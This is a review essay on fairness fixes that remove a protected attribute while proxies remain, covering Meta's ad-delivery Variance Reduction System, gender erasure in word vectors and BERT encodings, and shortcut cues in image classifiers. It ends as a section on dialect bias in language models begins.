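Before showing a user an advertisement, Meta runs an automatic auction among those competing for the space. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), the Meta team's paper on the VRS, describes a controller that can multiply an advertiser's bid to make its advertisement more or less likely to win. For each user, the controller receives an embedding (a numerical summary of the user's behaviour) and information about which groups the advertisement has under-served so far. The embedding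 comes from a model that predicts clicks without using protected attributes, so the controller is not given an individual user's sex or race.

The controller learns from group totals. Suppose an advertisement has reached too few women, and its next ten impressions go to seven women and three men. The reward is 7 − 3 = 4, plus random noise to protect privacy. Over many such batches, a neural network learns which embeddings tend to earn a positive reward. This works only if behaviour contains information about sex. The VRS therefore depends on the same correlations that made Special Ad Audiences fail, but uses them to reduce the skew. One drawback is that the controller will probably treat a woman whose behaviour resembles that of most men as if she were a man.

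Timmaraju and colleagues tested two versions of the system, one that only raised bids and one that also lowered every bid it did not raise. In a two-week experiment on Meta's platforms, the first version cut the share of housing advertisements with a variance above 10% by 54% for sex and 30% for race. The second cut it by 76% for sex and 54% for race. The researchers attributed the difference to unchanged bids, which still let advertisements reach over-served groups. The second version thus reduced variance partly by making some people less likely to see an advertisement.

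The VRS uses the eligible audience as its baseline, so it corrects skew that Meta's delivery introduces but not skew that comes from the advertiser. If an employer uploads a mostly male list, the eligible audience is mostly male too, and the VRS steers delivery toward that proportion. Timmaraju and colleagues considered the baseline reasonable because Meta already restricts how advertisers of housing, jobs and credit can target people, and because the baseline does not depend on Meta's ranking algorithms.

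### How Meta showed compliance

The settlement set targets for coverage, the share of housing advertisements whose variance stays within a threshold, rather than requiring every advertisement to be balanced. Among advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, 91.7% had to have a variance of at most 10% by sex, and 81.0% by estimated race. Separate targets applied to a 5% threshold and to advertisements with at least 300 impressions.

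Guidehouse checked Meta's figures every four months. For May to August 2024, it confirmed that Meta had exceeded every target. Among the larger advertisements, coverage at the 10% threshold was 95.1% for sex and 85.5% for estimated race. At the 5% threshold, it was 89.0% for sex, against a target of 84.5%, and 68.8% for estimated race, against a target of 61.0%. Guidehouse noted that the probability cut-off in the race estimates affected coverage and that the added noise could too, but found that neither changed its conclusion.

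Guidehouse's verification was limited. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that Meta proposed and paid the firm, although the Justice Department had to consent to the choice. Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied and ran no advertisements of its own, so it could do little to check their accuracy. It also received no information about costs.

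Imana and colleagues identified ways to meet the targets without improving access. The settlement counts impressions rather than the number of people reached. If men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman gives a variance of zero. The targets also give every advertisement above the minimum size the same weight. At the 10% threshold for race, up to 19% of these advertisements may miss the limit, and they could be the largest ones. In a sample of 32,867 US political advertisements, the largest 19% received 79% of all impressions. This calculation uses political advertisements as a stand-in for housing advertisements to show what the rules permit, and is not evidence that Meta applied the system selectively.

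Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that the VRS covers only race and gender, not combinations of the two. An ad that reached only white women and Black men in equal numbers could look balanced on both measures while excluding Black women and white men. Age was among the fields deleted in 2019, but the VRS does not correct for it.

### Whether under-served groups saw more advertisements

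Imana and colleagues also tested the system directly by running 36 pairs of identical advertisements, half to measure sex and half to measure race. They labelled one advertisement in each pair as housing to activate the VRS. The advertisements were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Each ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20, with audiences drawn from North Carolina voter records and balanced by race and sex.

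Without the VRS, the variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by sex changed less because 15 of the 18 advertisements were already below 5%. The researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average delivery of the advertisements that used the VRS, which may make those advertisements look closer to the baseline than they were. But the hair-product advertisement is good evidence that the VRS had a real effect, because Black users received 60–65% of its impressions without the VRS and 43–44% with it.

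The VRS narrowed the gap, but on average it also reduced the number of people an advertisement reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%. The hair-product advertisement was normally shown disproportionately to Black users and women, and the VRS reduced the number of people it reached in both groups. In four of six comparisons, the other group's numbers fell as well. In a fifth, one group lost substantially and the other made no corresponding gain. In these tests, the gap narrowed mainly because over-served groups saw fewer advertisements rather than because under-served groups saw more, an effect researchers call levelling down. This breakdown covers one product and small budgets, so the balance could be different for large housing campaigns.

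The loss of reach was avoidable. Imana and colleagues also divided the $20 equally between four separate campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In most comparisons, this reached more people in every group than the VRS did, at a lower cost per person. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, and most advertisers do not know the race of the people they want to reach, but Meta could divide the budget for them with the estimates it already uses. Meta could also keep the VRS but prevent it from reducing an advertisement's total impressions.

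### Meta's position and the system in 2026

In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023), Meta's vice president of civil rights, wrote that the aim was for the audience that sees an advertisement to more closely reflect the people eligible to see it. He emphasised that independent reports had confirmed Meta's compliance. By the settlement's measure, the VRS did what Meta had promised, but neither that measure nor the aim Austin described requires more people to see an advertisement.

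Meta extended the VRS to US job and credit advertisements in 2023, although the settlement did not require this, and said housing and job advertisements in Canada would soon follow. The voluntary version appears weaker. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product advertisement as employment or credit instead of housing, Black users received 55–60% of its impressions, much closer to the result without the VRS. Meta has not published coverage targets for these categories, so outsiders cannot check whether it meets its own standard.

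Court oversight of the settlement was due to run until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department, so Meta's legal obligation may have ended. The last compliance report listed in the department's summary of the case is from October 2024 and was revised that December. In January 2026, the department's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement* was still dated January 2025. Austin's statement, last updated in December 2023, was still online in July 2026 with no notice that Meta had withdrawn the system. These public records do not show whether Meta still uses the VRS or how well it now performs.

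## Word vectors: gender removed from one direction and found in others

A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word. Training sets the numbers according to which words appear near one another in a large body of text, so words with similar meanings get similar vectors. Word vectors have no separate field for sex that researchers could delete, as insurers and Facebook could, so researchers looked for a direction in the vectors that carried gender and removed it.

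Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied a popular set of word vectors trained on Google News articles, in which a list of 300 numbers represents each word. Differences between these vectors capture relationships between words. The difference between "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between "king" and "queen", so arithmetic on the vectors can complete the analogy "man is to king as woman is to queen". The same arithmetic completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". The researchers generated 150 analogies from the pair "she" and "he" and showed each to ten crowd workers. For 29 of the analogies, at least five workers saw a gender stereotype.

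### Subtracting the gender direction

To find the gender direction, Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and calculated the difference between the vectors in each pair. They then found the single direction, g, that accounts for most of the variation in these differences. For any word vector w, the dot product w · g (multiply the matching numbers and add the results) measures how far the word leans towards one gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues left gender in words that have it by definition, such as "queen". They replaced every other vector with

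w′ = (w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖

The top line subtracts the projection of w onto g, the part of w that lies along the gender direction, and the bottom line rescales the result to length 1. A further step made each neutral word equally similar to both members of pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather".

Suppose vectors have only two numbers, of which the first is the gender direction, with positive values for female:

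| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| receptionist | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| captain | (−0.6, −0.8) | (0, −1) |
| architect | (−0.8, −0.6) | (0, −1) |

Every word now scores zero on the banned feature, w · g. But the second number still separates female-stereotyped jobs from male-stereotyped ones, so it can substitute for the banned feature. The example is extreme because only one number is left. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, and each can carry a little of the same information.

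Bolukbasi and colleagues identified a related problem they called indirect bias. "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", presumably because "receptionist" and "softball" both have female associations. They attributed 67% of the similarity between these two words to gender. However, they calculated this share by comparing the similarity before and after removing the gender direction g, so the measure cannot detect gender associations in other directions.

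### The tests in *Lipstick on a Pig*

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked for these remaining associations in the edited Google News vectors and in GN-GloVe, a second set whose training concentrates gender in the last number of each vector so that users can drop that number. They labelled words as male- or female-biased by their position on the he–she direction in the unedited vectors, then checked whether they could still recover the labels from the edited vectors.

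In the first test, an algorithm sorted the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters without using the labels. In the second, a classifier learned from 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and predicted the labels of the other 4,000. The third test measured how strongly a word's original bias correlated with the share of male-biased words among its nearest neighbours.

| Test | Google News, before | Google News, after | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
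|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the labels | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy on new words | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation with neighbours, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation with neighbours, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Random guessing would score about 50% in the first two rows, so most of the information survived.

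Words with the same stereotype stayed close together because removing one direction barely changes the similarity between most pairs of words. If "nurse" and "receptionist" have a similarity of 0.5, and each has a component of 0.2 along g, the gender direction contributes only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to their similarity. After subtraction and rescaling, the similarity is 0.46 / 0.96, or about 0.48. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but its neighbours are still words such as "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

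Some of this closeness would exist without any stereotypes, since nurses and caregivers do similar work, but the neighbour test still counts it as bias. The clustering and classifier tests also used the most strongly biased words, which are the easiest to sort. Gonen and Goldberg warned that a résumé classifier could still favour men on the basis of stereotyped words, the same risk that Amazon's developers faced, but they did not test one. Their results show that the information was available, but not how much of it a real system would use.

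### Removing every direction that a classifier finds

A hand-picked direction clearly missed a lot. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let classifiers find the directions instead. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier, which predicts gender from a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector.
2. Subtract from every vector its component along the classifier's weights, so that this classifier can no longer tell the groups apart.
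3. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors, and repeat until no new linear classifier does better than chance.

Thirty-five rounds of removing learned directions from GloVe vectors reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male- and female-biased words from 100% to 49.3%. The result depended on how the directions were chosen as well as how many were removed. Accuracy was 54.4% after removing ten learned directions, compared with 80.7% after removing ten defined by hand-picked word pairs.

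A small neural network, however, could still recover gender from the final vectors with 85.0% accuracy. A support vector machine with a curved boundary, the type of classifier Gonen and Goldberg had used, scored no better than chance, so anyone who repeated only their classifier test would have concluded that gender was gone. A good deal of bias also remained in the neighbour test, where the correlation for professions fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

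Each round also deletes a dimension that may hold other information. Ravfogel and colleagues applied 300 rounds to biographies encoded by BERT, a language model from Google, and then predicted each person's profession. The gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their true profession fell from 0.184 to 0.095, but overall accuracy also fell, from 80.9% to 75.2%. That many rounds may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reported that a single well-chosen projection protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds did, and disturbed the other relationships between words less.

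### LEACE and its guarantee

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly what an edit must achieve to defeat every linear classifier. If X is the vector and Z is the attribute to erase, then the average vector must be the same in every group:

E[X | Z = z] = E[X] for every group z

This is equivalent to zero covariance between Z and every number in the vector. It is sufficient because a linear classifier's average score for a group depends only on the group's average vector, so groups with the same average vector get the same average score. For the usual (convex) loss functions, replacing individual scores with their group average never increases the expected loss, so a constant guess does at least as well as any linear classifier.

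Many edits satisfy this condition. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by the average squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X])

Here W rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, P keeps only the part of the rescaled data that correlates with Z, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula subtracts that part from x. It needs no repeated training, and for an attribute with two values it removes only one direction, which is enough because LEACE targets the difference between the group averages. The he–she direction and the weights of a trained classifier usually don't align with that difference, so removing them leaves some of it in place.

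When Belrose and colleagues applied the edit to BERT's encodings of biographies, newly trained linear classifiers could predict gender no better than chance.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A nonlinear classifier can still detect gender when the averages for men and women are equal. Suppose that on some dimension half the women have the value 1 and half have −1, while every man has 0. Both groups average 0, so LEACE would not change this dimension. But squaring the value gives 1 for every woman and 0 for every man.

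The same weakness matters inside a language model, where a layer after the edit can apply a nonlinear calculation like this squaring and make gender available to linear classifiers again. Belrose and colleagues therefore proposed "concept scrubbing", which applies LEACE at every layer. Each edit changes the activations in all later layers, so edits fitted separately on the original model might no longer fit. They instead fitted the edits in order, each on the output of the layers already edited.

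A third gap appeared when they retrained a classifier. They measured how much the rate of correctly recognised professions differed between men and women, using a root-mean-square average over the professions. LEACE reduced this difference from 0.198 to 0.084, with a profession accuracy of 77.3%. When they refitted the profession classifier on the edited vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the difference rose to 0.158, which undid about two-thirds of the improvement. This is feature substitution, because training rewarded accuracy and the classifier gained 0.8 percentage points by using features that the edit had left behind.

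Although the retrained classifier was linear, its result does not contradict the guarantee, because the guarantee concerns averages over the whole dataset, while the test compares men and women in the same profession. Ravfogel and colleagues had already warned that gender might be hidden in a dataset as a whole but still recoverable among the nurses alone.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that this conflict is unavoidable for linear classifiers when the attribute is associated with the task. Suppose that 80% of the women in a dataset and 20% of the men are nurses, and everyone else is a surgeon. Take a linear score that is one point higher for nurses than for surgeons. If gender made no difference within either profession, women would score 0.6 points higher than men overall. LEACE requires equal overall averages, so men must score higher than women in the same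 profession, by 0.6 points if the difference is the same in both. Removing both the overall difference and the differences within professions would also remove the linear signal that distinguishes nurses from surgeons.

He and colleagues tested LEACE on image encodings from four general-purpose models, using 85 pairs of attributes of celebrities' faces. In all four models, the erased attribute was still detectable among images with the same task label. They also studied chest X-rays, where the task was to diagnose a collapsed lung and the erased attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube. The tube remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though a classifier that used only the edited encodings predicted it less well than the diagnosis alone would, a result that might suggest LEACE had worked.

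Their alternative equalises the averages separately within each diagnosis. It leaves in place what the diagnosis reveals about the tube and removes only what the encoding adds. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the diagnostic performance that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE, while keeping leakage within diagnoses close to LEACE's level. As in insurance, the right remedy depends on which differences the developer considers legitimate. A developer who wants equal overall outcomes for men and women would need a different edit.

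### Nonlinear erasure in 2025 and 2026

Belrose and colleagues conjectured that no practical edit to the vectors could hide an attribute from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless the developer knew in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the vectors could contain the attribute in an encrypted form that neither an erasure method nor an auditor could find. Later methods are better at hiding attributes from the classifiers researchers use, but they have not disproved the conjecture.

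LEOPARD, the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), reduced probe accuracy to near-random levels in some configurations. The attribute became steadily harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions, but keeping fewer dimensions also leaves less room for other information in the vectors.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested earlier erasers with several nonlinear probes and reported the highest accuracy any probe reached. They used biographies labelled by gender and two sets of tweets labelled by race. With a version of BERT fine-tuned for each task, a probe could still predict the attribute with accuracy 12 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best earlier eraser. With the original BERT, accuracy was 8 to 12 points above chance. Some of the earlier erasers were nonlinear and protected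 against one class of nonlinear classifier, but a different class could still recover the attribute.

Their own method, Obliviator, repeatedly transforms the vectors to reduce a measure of statistical dependence between them and the attribute. In theory, the measure is zero only if the two are completely independent. Obliviator brought the strongest probe close to chance in all these tests. The loss of task accuracy varied with the model and with whether the eraser could use the task labels. For biographies encoded by the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with profession labels available, profession accuracy fell only mildly. Task accuracy fell more for BERT, and it also fell more when Akbari and colleagues strengthened the association between race and sentiment in the data. However, a finite sample can only estimate the dependence, and the estimate assumes that any relationship is reasonably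 smooth. The encrypted attribute that Belrose and colleagues imagined would violate that assumption.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) likewise concludes that existing nonlinear methods offer limited guarantees. It proposes a method whose guarantee holds if the edited vector is independent of the attribute and the two together are enough to reconstruct the original vector. Independence is difficult to establish. Training an encoder until an opposing classifier fails to predict the attribute is not enough, because a classifier trained afterwards may still predict it.

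### Debiased models in which the bias was easier to find

The methods above edit a model's internal vectors directly. Developers more often change how a model is trained and then check its answers. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) examined how such training changes affect the vectors.

They studied shortcuts in language tasks rather than social prejudice. In one task, a model must decide whether one sentence implies another. In the training data, when the second sentence uses only words from the first, the first usually implies it. Models therefore learn to rely on the overlap, and wrongly accept that "the doctor paid the actor" implies "the actor paid the doctor". The debiasing methods first train a weak model that picks up the shortcut, then use its predictions to make the main model's training depend less on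 examples the shortcut solves.

Debiasing worked by the usual test. On one dataset, the eight debiased models were right on 53% to 75% of the misleading pairs with overlapping words, compared with 38.9% for the ordinary model. But a linear probe also detected the overlap more accurately in the debiased models' vectors (91% to 94%) than in the ordinary model's (88.8%). A second measure, which accounts for how easily the probe learns, rose by more, from 3.2 to between 3.6 and 4.9. When Mendelson and Belinkov strengthened one debiasing method, the shortcut became even easier to extract.

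Across seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, models that resisted the shortcut better usually made it easier to extract. The correlation was positive in six cases, from 0.29 to 0.76, and negative in one. Each correlation rests on only six to eight models, and two methods did not make word overlap easier to extract on a second dataset. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) independently supports the overall finding, reporting that every debiasing method it compared, except its own, made several biases easier to extract.

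The models' answers improved after debiasing, so this does not mean that debiasing made them more biased. A model may need to detect overlapping words to discount them. The practical risk is that a new classifier, later trained on the same vectors without the debiasing method, could easily use the shortcut.

### Testing for presence and for use

A probe can establish that information is present, but a weak result is meaningful only if the probe had a fair chance of finding it. The classifier that guided the edit can't provide this test, because the edit was designed to make it fail. A new linear probe is also uninformative if it uses the same data as LEACE because, as He et al. point out, its score on those examples must equal chance by construction. The auditor needs to train new probes after the edit and evaluate them on examples that weren't used to fit the eraser or the probes.

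Audits should also use different kinds of probes, since a neural network scored 85% on vectors where a support vector machine found nothing. The probes should also test for leakage within groups. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) trained separate probes for each task label and found that low leakage overall did not generally mean low leakage among examples with the same label. If developers later use a probe as a training penalty, they need other probes for the audit.

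Researchers test whether a model uses the information by removing it and measuring what changes. Belrose and colleagues did this with parts of speech, such as noun and verb, in BERT. Erasing them had little effect on the model's word predictions before layer 8 and the greatest effect at layer 11, but linear probes detected parts of speech best in earlier layers. A developer who relied on probes alone would have looked in the wrong layers for the model's dependence on grammar.

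Such experiments need a control, because almost any damage to a model makes it worse. Belrose and colleagues also erased the same number of random directions at every layer of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Its prediction error stayed at 0.69 bits per byte of text, compared with 1.73 when they erased part-of-speech information. An older erasure method raised the error to 3.24, which they attributed to damage to other useful features. If they had used only that method, they would have greatly overestimated how much the model relied on parts of speech.

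The corresponding test for a fairness edit is to retrain the classifier that will make the decisions and measure again how it treats each group, as Belrose and colleagues did with professions.

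## Image classifiers: correcting for the background increased reliance on other cues

An image classifier can learn to recognise an object partly from its surroundings. If most waterbirds in the training photographs are on water, a model can identify many of them from the water alone, but it will then make mistakes when a waterbird is on land. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo et al., 2024) uses the term "shortcut" for this reliance on features irrelevant to the intended task. Training tends to favour a shortcut when it is easier to learn or less noisy than the relevant features.

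Developers can correct for the background, but photographs usually contain other cues that predict the label. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) tested whether correcting for one cue makes models depend more on another. They built a dataset, UrbanCars, with two controlled cues whose effects they could measure separately.

### UrbanCars and its three gaps

The task is to classify a car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. Li and colleagues pasted each car onto a city or rural background and added an object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training images, the background and the object each match the car's type 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both therefore match in 90.25% of images, only the object matches in 4.75%, only the background matches in another 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%. With 4,000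 training images of each type, only about ten urban cars have both a rural background and a farm animal.

If developers correct for the background, the background is the banned feature, but the property they want to remove is reliance on anything other than the car. The object is the obvious substitute, and training still pushes the classifier to use it because it predicts the label in 95% of training images.

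Li and colleagues calculate a model's accuracy on the usual mix of images, weighting each combination by its frequency in training. They then measure how much accuracy changes when only the background misleads (the background gap), when only the object misleads (the object gap) and when both mislead (the combined gap). A ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, scored 97.6% on the usual mix after standard training. Its gaps were −15.3 points for the background, −11.2 for the object and −69.2 for both. Its accuracy when both cues misled was therefore about 28%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

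Researchers more often report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the eight combinations of car, background and object. In the worst group, the background and the object are usually both misleading. Correcting for the background helps this group even if the model still depends on the object, so worst-group accuracy can rise while the object gap widens.

### Correcting for one cue at a time

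Li and colleagues tried four correction methods that need labels for the cue. Group DRO gives more weight to whichever group the model currently performs worst on. Domain-independent training fits a separate output layer for each type of background or object. Subsampling discards images until every group is the same size. Last-layer retraining uses a similarly balanced set to retrain only the model's final layer.

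| Method | Cue labelled | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Domain-independent | background | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| Subsampling | background | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Last-layer retraining | background | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| Group DRO | object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
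| Domain-independent | object | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 |
| Subsampling | object | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | object | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |

All eight corrections reduced the gap for the labelled cue and enlarged the gap for the other. Correcting for the background enlarged the object gap by 2 to 25 points, and correcting for the object enlarged the background gap by 4 to 45 points. The combined gap shrank every time. Domain-independent training with background labels raised accuracy from about 28% to about 70% when both cues were misleading, but more than doubled the object gap.

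Subsampling had the largest side effects, perhaps partly because it leaves few images for learning about cars. Balancing the backgrounds reduces the 8,000 training images to about 800. Balancing both cues leaves about 80, and accuracy on the usual mix fell to 71.1%.

The same methods reduced all three gaps when given labels for both cues. Domain-independent training brought the gaps to −2.2, −1.0 and +0.4, although accuracy on the usual mix fell to 89.0%. Developers rarely have such complete labels for real photographs.

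Other methods try to infer the shortcut from the order in which a model learns. One of them, EIIL, trains a model briefly and uses its early predictions to infer the shortcut. After one pass through the UrbanCars data, a standard model's predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After two passes, they matched each about 71% of the time. When EIIL used the first-pass model, it therefore corrected mainly for the background, and the object gap grew to −24.7. When it used the second-pass model, the object gap shrank to −6.8, but the background gap grew to −21.5.

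Later comparisons often leave out these side effects. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports a worst-group accuracy of 50.6% for EIIL on UrbanCars, against 28.4% for standard training, but does not mention that the object gap more than doubled. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) also compares methods by worst-group and average accuracy. Its own method reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.0% without labels for the cues, but this score does not show whether any of the separate gaps grew.

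### Why the other gap grows

The obvious explanation is that training gives more weight to the object once the background is no longer useful. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows that the gap can grow even if the object's weight stays the same. In a simplified model, the evidence from each cue adds up:

score = w(car) ± w ± w(object), where w = log(ρ / (1 − ρ))

Here ρ is how often a cue points to the correct label in training. Each cue adds its weight to the total when it points to the correct label and subtracts it when it misleads, and the model is right if the total is above zero. The background and object each have a weight of about 2.9 because each is right 95% of the time. Suppose the model can judge the car itself correctly 90% of the time, which gives the car a weight of 2.2.

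If only the object is misleading, the score is 2.2 + 2.9 − 2.9 = 2.2, and the model is right. After a correction removes the background's weight, the score is 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7, and the model is wrong. The object's weight is unchanged, but the background no longer offsets it. If both cues are misleading, the same correction raises the score from about −3.7 to −0.7, so the worst group improves.

The UrbanCars results are partly consistent with this. If a model has stopped using the background, a misleading object should reduce accuracy by the same amount whether the background helps or misleads. With background labels, the object and combined gaps were almost equal for domain-independent training (−27.0 and −25.2) and subsampling (−36.4 and −35.8). But these figures don't rule out an increase in the object's weight as well. In either case, the object now determines answers that the model previously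 got right.

Alavi also trained classifiers on photographs of cats and dogs with four added cues, such as a coloured border. When a correction removed a helpful cue and another, uncorrected cue was misleading, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points. Correcting for all four cues raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 70.9%. With eight cues, correcting for only four reduced accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only the other four were misleading.

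This side effect can be avoided. In *GRIT*, Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025) worked with fixed image vectors from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. They compared pairs of images that differed only in one cue and removed the directions in which the paired vectors differed most, much as researchers had removed gender from word vectors. Using 256 pairs with different backgrounds raised accuracy on images with misleading backgrounds from 45.4% to 88.5%, but lowered it on images with misleading objects from 76.0% to 68.4%. Using 256 pairs with different objects improved accuracy on both kinds of image. An equal mix of both types of pair gave the highest accuracy on the worst-performing group of images, 71.9%, compared with 56.7% for background pairs alone and 43.8% for object pairs alone.

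### ImageNet-W and the carton watermark

In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Li and colleagues also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. Many of the training images of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, often the name of a carton factory, but none of the carton images in the validation set do. To test whether models rely on the watermark, Li and colleagues created ImageNet-W by placing a transparent watermark on every validation image.

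The watermark reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Part of this drop could come from the watermark obscuring the picture, but the model also became much more likely to predict "carton", and its accuracy on actual cartons rose by 40 points. The average drop across the models tested was 10.7 points. The drop depends on the watermark's text. The ImageNet-W watermark was the most damaging of seven candidates, and the other six reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy by 3 to 12 points.

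Li and colleagues then retrained the ResNet-50's last layer with images altered to discourage particular shortcuts. They pasted objects onto backgrounds from other classes to discourage reliance on the background, and redrew photographs in different artistic styles to discourage reliance on texture. Neither alteration removes the watermark. Changing the background leaves it in place because it lies over the object, and changing the style can even make its outline clearer.

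After either correction, adding the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points, compared with 30 points without correction. This is weak evidence of greater reliance, because the validation set has only 50 images per class, so the 6-point difference is three images. Across all classes, the drop in accuracy from adding the watermark hardly changed: it was 25.4 points without correction, 25.0 with the background correction and 25.9 with the texture correction. The ImageNet results clearly show that these corrections left the watermark shortcut in place, but UrbanCars provides much better evidence that a correction can make another cue more harmful.

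### Last Layer Ensemble

Li and colleagues' remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, corrects for several known cues together. Simply training one output layer on all the altered images can work badly, because an alteration that weakens one cue may strengthen another. They instead use a separate output layer for each cue:

1. Create a set of training images for each cue in which that cue is altered, for instance by swapping city and rural backgrounds.
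2. Train one output layer on each altered set and one on the original images. All the layers use the same internal image features.
3. Train another classifier to recognise which alteration, if any, an image resembles.
4. For a new image, combine the output layers' scores, giving more weight to the layers whose training images it most resembles.

On UrbanCars, this reduced the gaps to −2.1 for the background, −2.7 for the object and −5.9 for both, while accuracy on the usual mix remained 96.7%. On ImageNet, the drop caused by the watermark shrank from 25.4 points to 6.2, and the rise in carton accuracy from 30 points to 10. The background gap fell from 5.2 points to 3.8. Texture remained a serious problem, as accuracy still dropped by 61.0 points on artistically restyled images, compared with 69.4 before. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images barely changed.

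The weighting in step 4 was important, because with a plain average of the output layers the watermark still reduced accuracy by 17.8 points. A single output layer trained on all the altered images came much closer to the full method on this measure, with a drop of 6.7 points, but did worse on backgrounds and cartons.

Last Layer Ensemble does not need labels for the cues in each image, but developers must know the types of cue in advance and be able to alter them. This was easy for UrbanCars because the researchers had assembled the images from separate parts. The method would not have helped with the carton watermark before anyone had noticed the watermark.

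### Unknown cues and newer models

No method can identify every unwanted cue from the training data alone because, as Alavi notes, two causal explanations can fit the same data but differ on which feature will remain reliable. A method therefore needs some further assumption. *Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an image is easier to learn when more of its irrelevant cues point to the correct label. It sets images aside as the model learns them, so that training moves on to less obvious cues, and uses the resulting order to train a second model. This reduced the average of the three UrbanCars gaps from 31.9 points to 10.6. On ImageNet-W, the accuracy drop was 14.8 points, about half that of standard training but more than twice that of Last Layer Ensemble, which uses knowledge of the watermark.

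Alavi instead used language and vision models to suggest cues from a classifier's mistakes, then tested whether altering each one changed the classifier's score. On UrbanCars, the search identified both the background and the object. With the exact alterations available for this dataset, worst-group accuracy rose from 20.0% to 94.1% and all three gaps closed. With alterations made by an image generator, accuracy reached only 72.0%. The generator often failed to change the cue, so finding a cue automatically was easier than removing it.

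An audit can also miss cues that duplicate one another. In the experiment with eight cues, altering one rarely changed the classifier's answer because the others outweighed it. Counting changed answers revealed no cues in three of five runs, while measuring changes in the underlying score revealed all eight.

Larger training sets have not removed the problem. Li and colleagues found that a model pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, with only its output layer trained on ImageNet, had a background gap of 10.4 points, compared with 5.4 for a model of the same design trained only on ImageNet. CLIP was much less sensitive to the watermark than the ResNet-50, but still lost about 4 points. The type of training may matter more than its scale. *SwordBench* (2026) found that text watermarks misled CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images paired with text, but did not reduce the accuracy of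 DINOv2, which learns from images alone. This test covered only ten classes and does not rule out other shortcuts in DINOv2.

Models that answer questions about images have similar weaknesses. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of them on 124 misleading patterns and found that even the strongest often relied on these patterns. Further training on artificial examples improved their answers on patterns the training didn't include, which suggests a correction can extend beyond the cues developers list. The training also reduced overall performance.

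## Language models that stopped voicing racial stereotypes and still acted on dialect

Developers train language models to avoid racist statements, but a model can still infer a writer's race from other cues, much as insurers can infer a driver's sex from other rating factors. One such cue is African American English (AAE), a dialect with its own consistent grammar. Here the banned feature is the openly racist statement, the possible substitute is dialect, and the target property is prejudice in how the model judges people.

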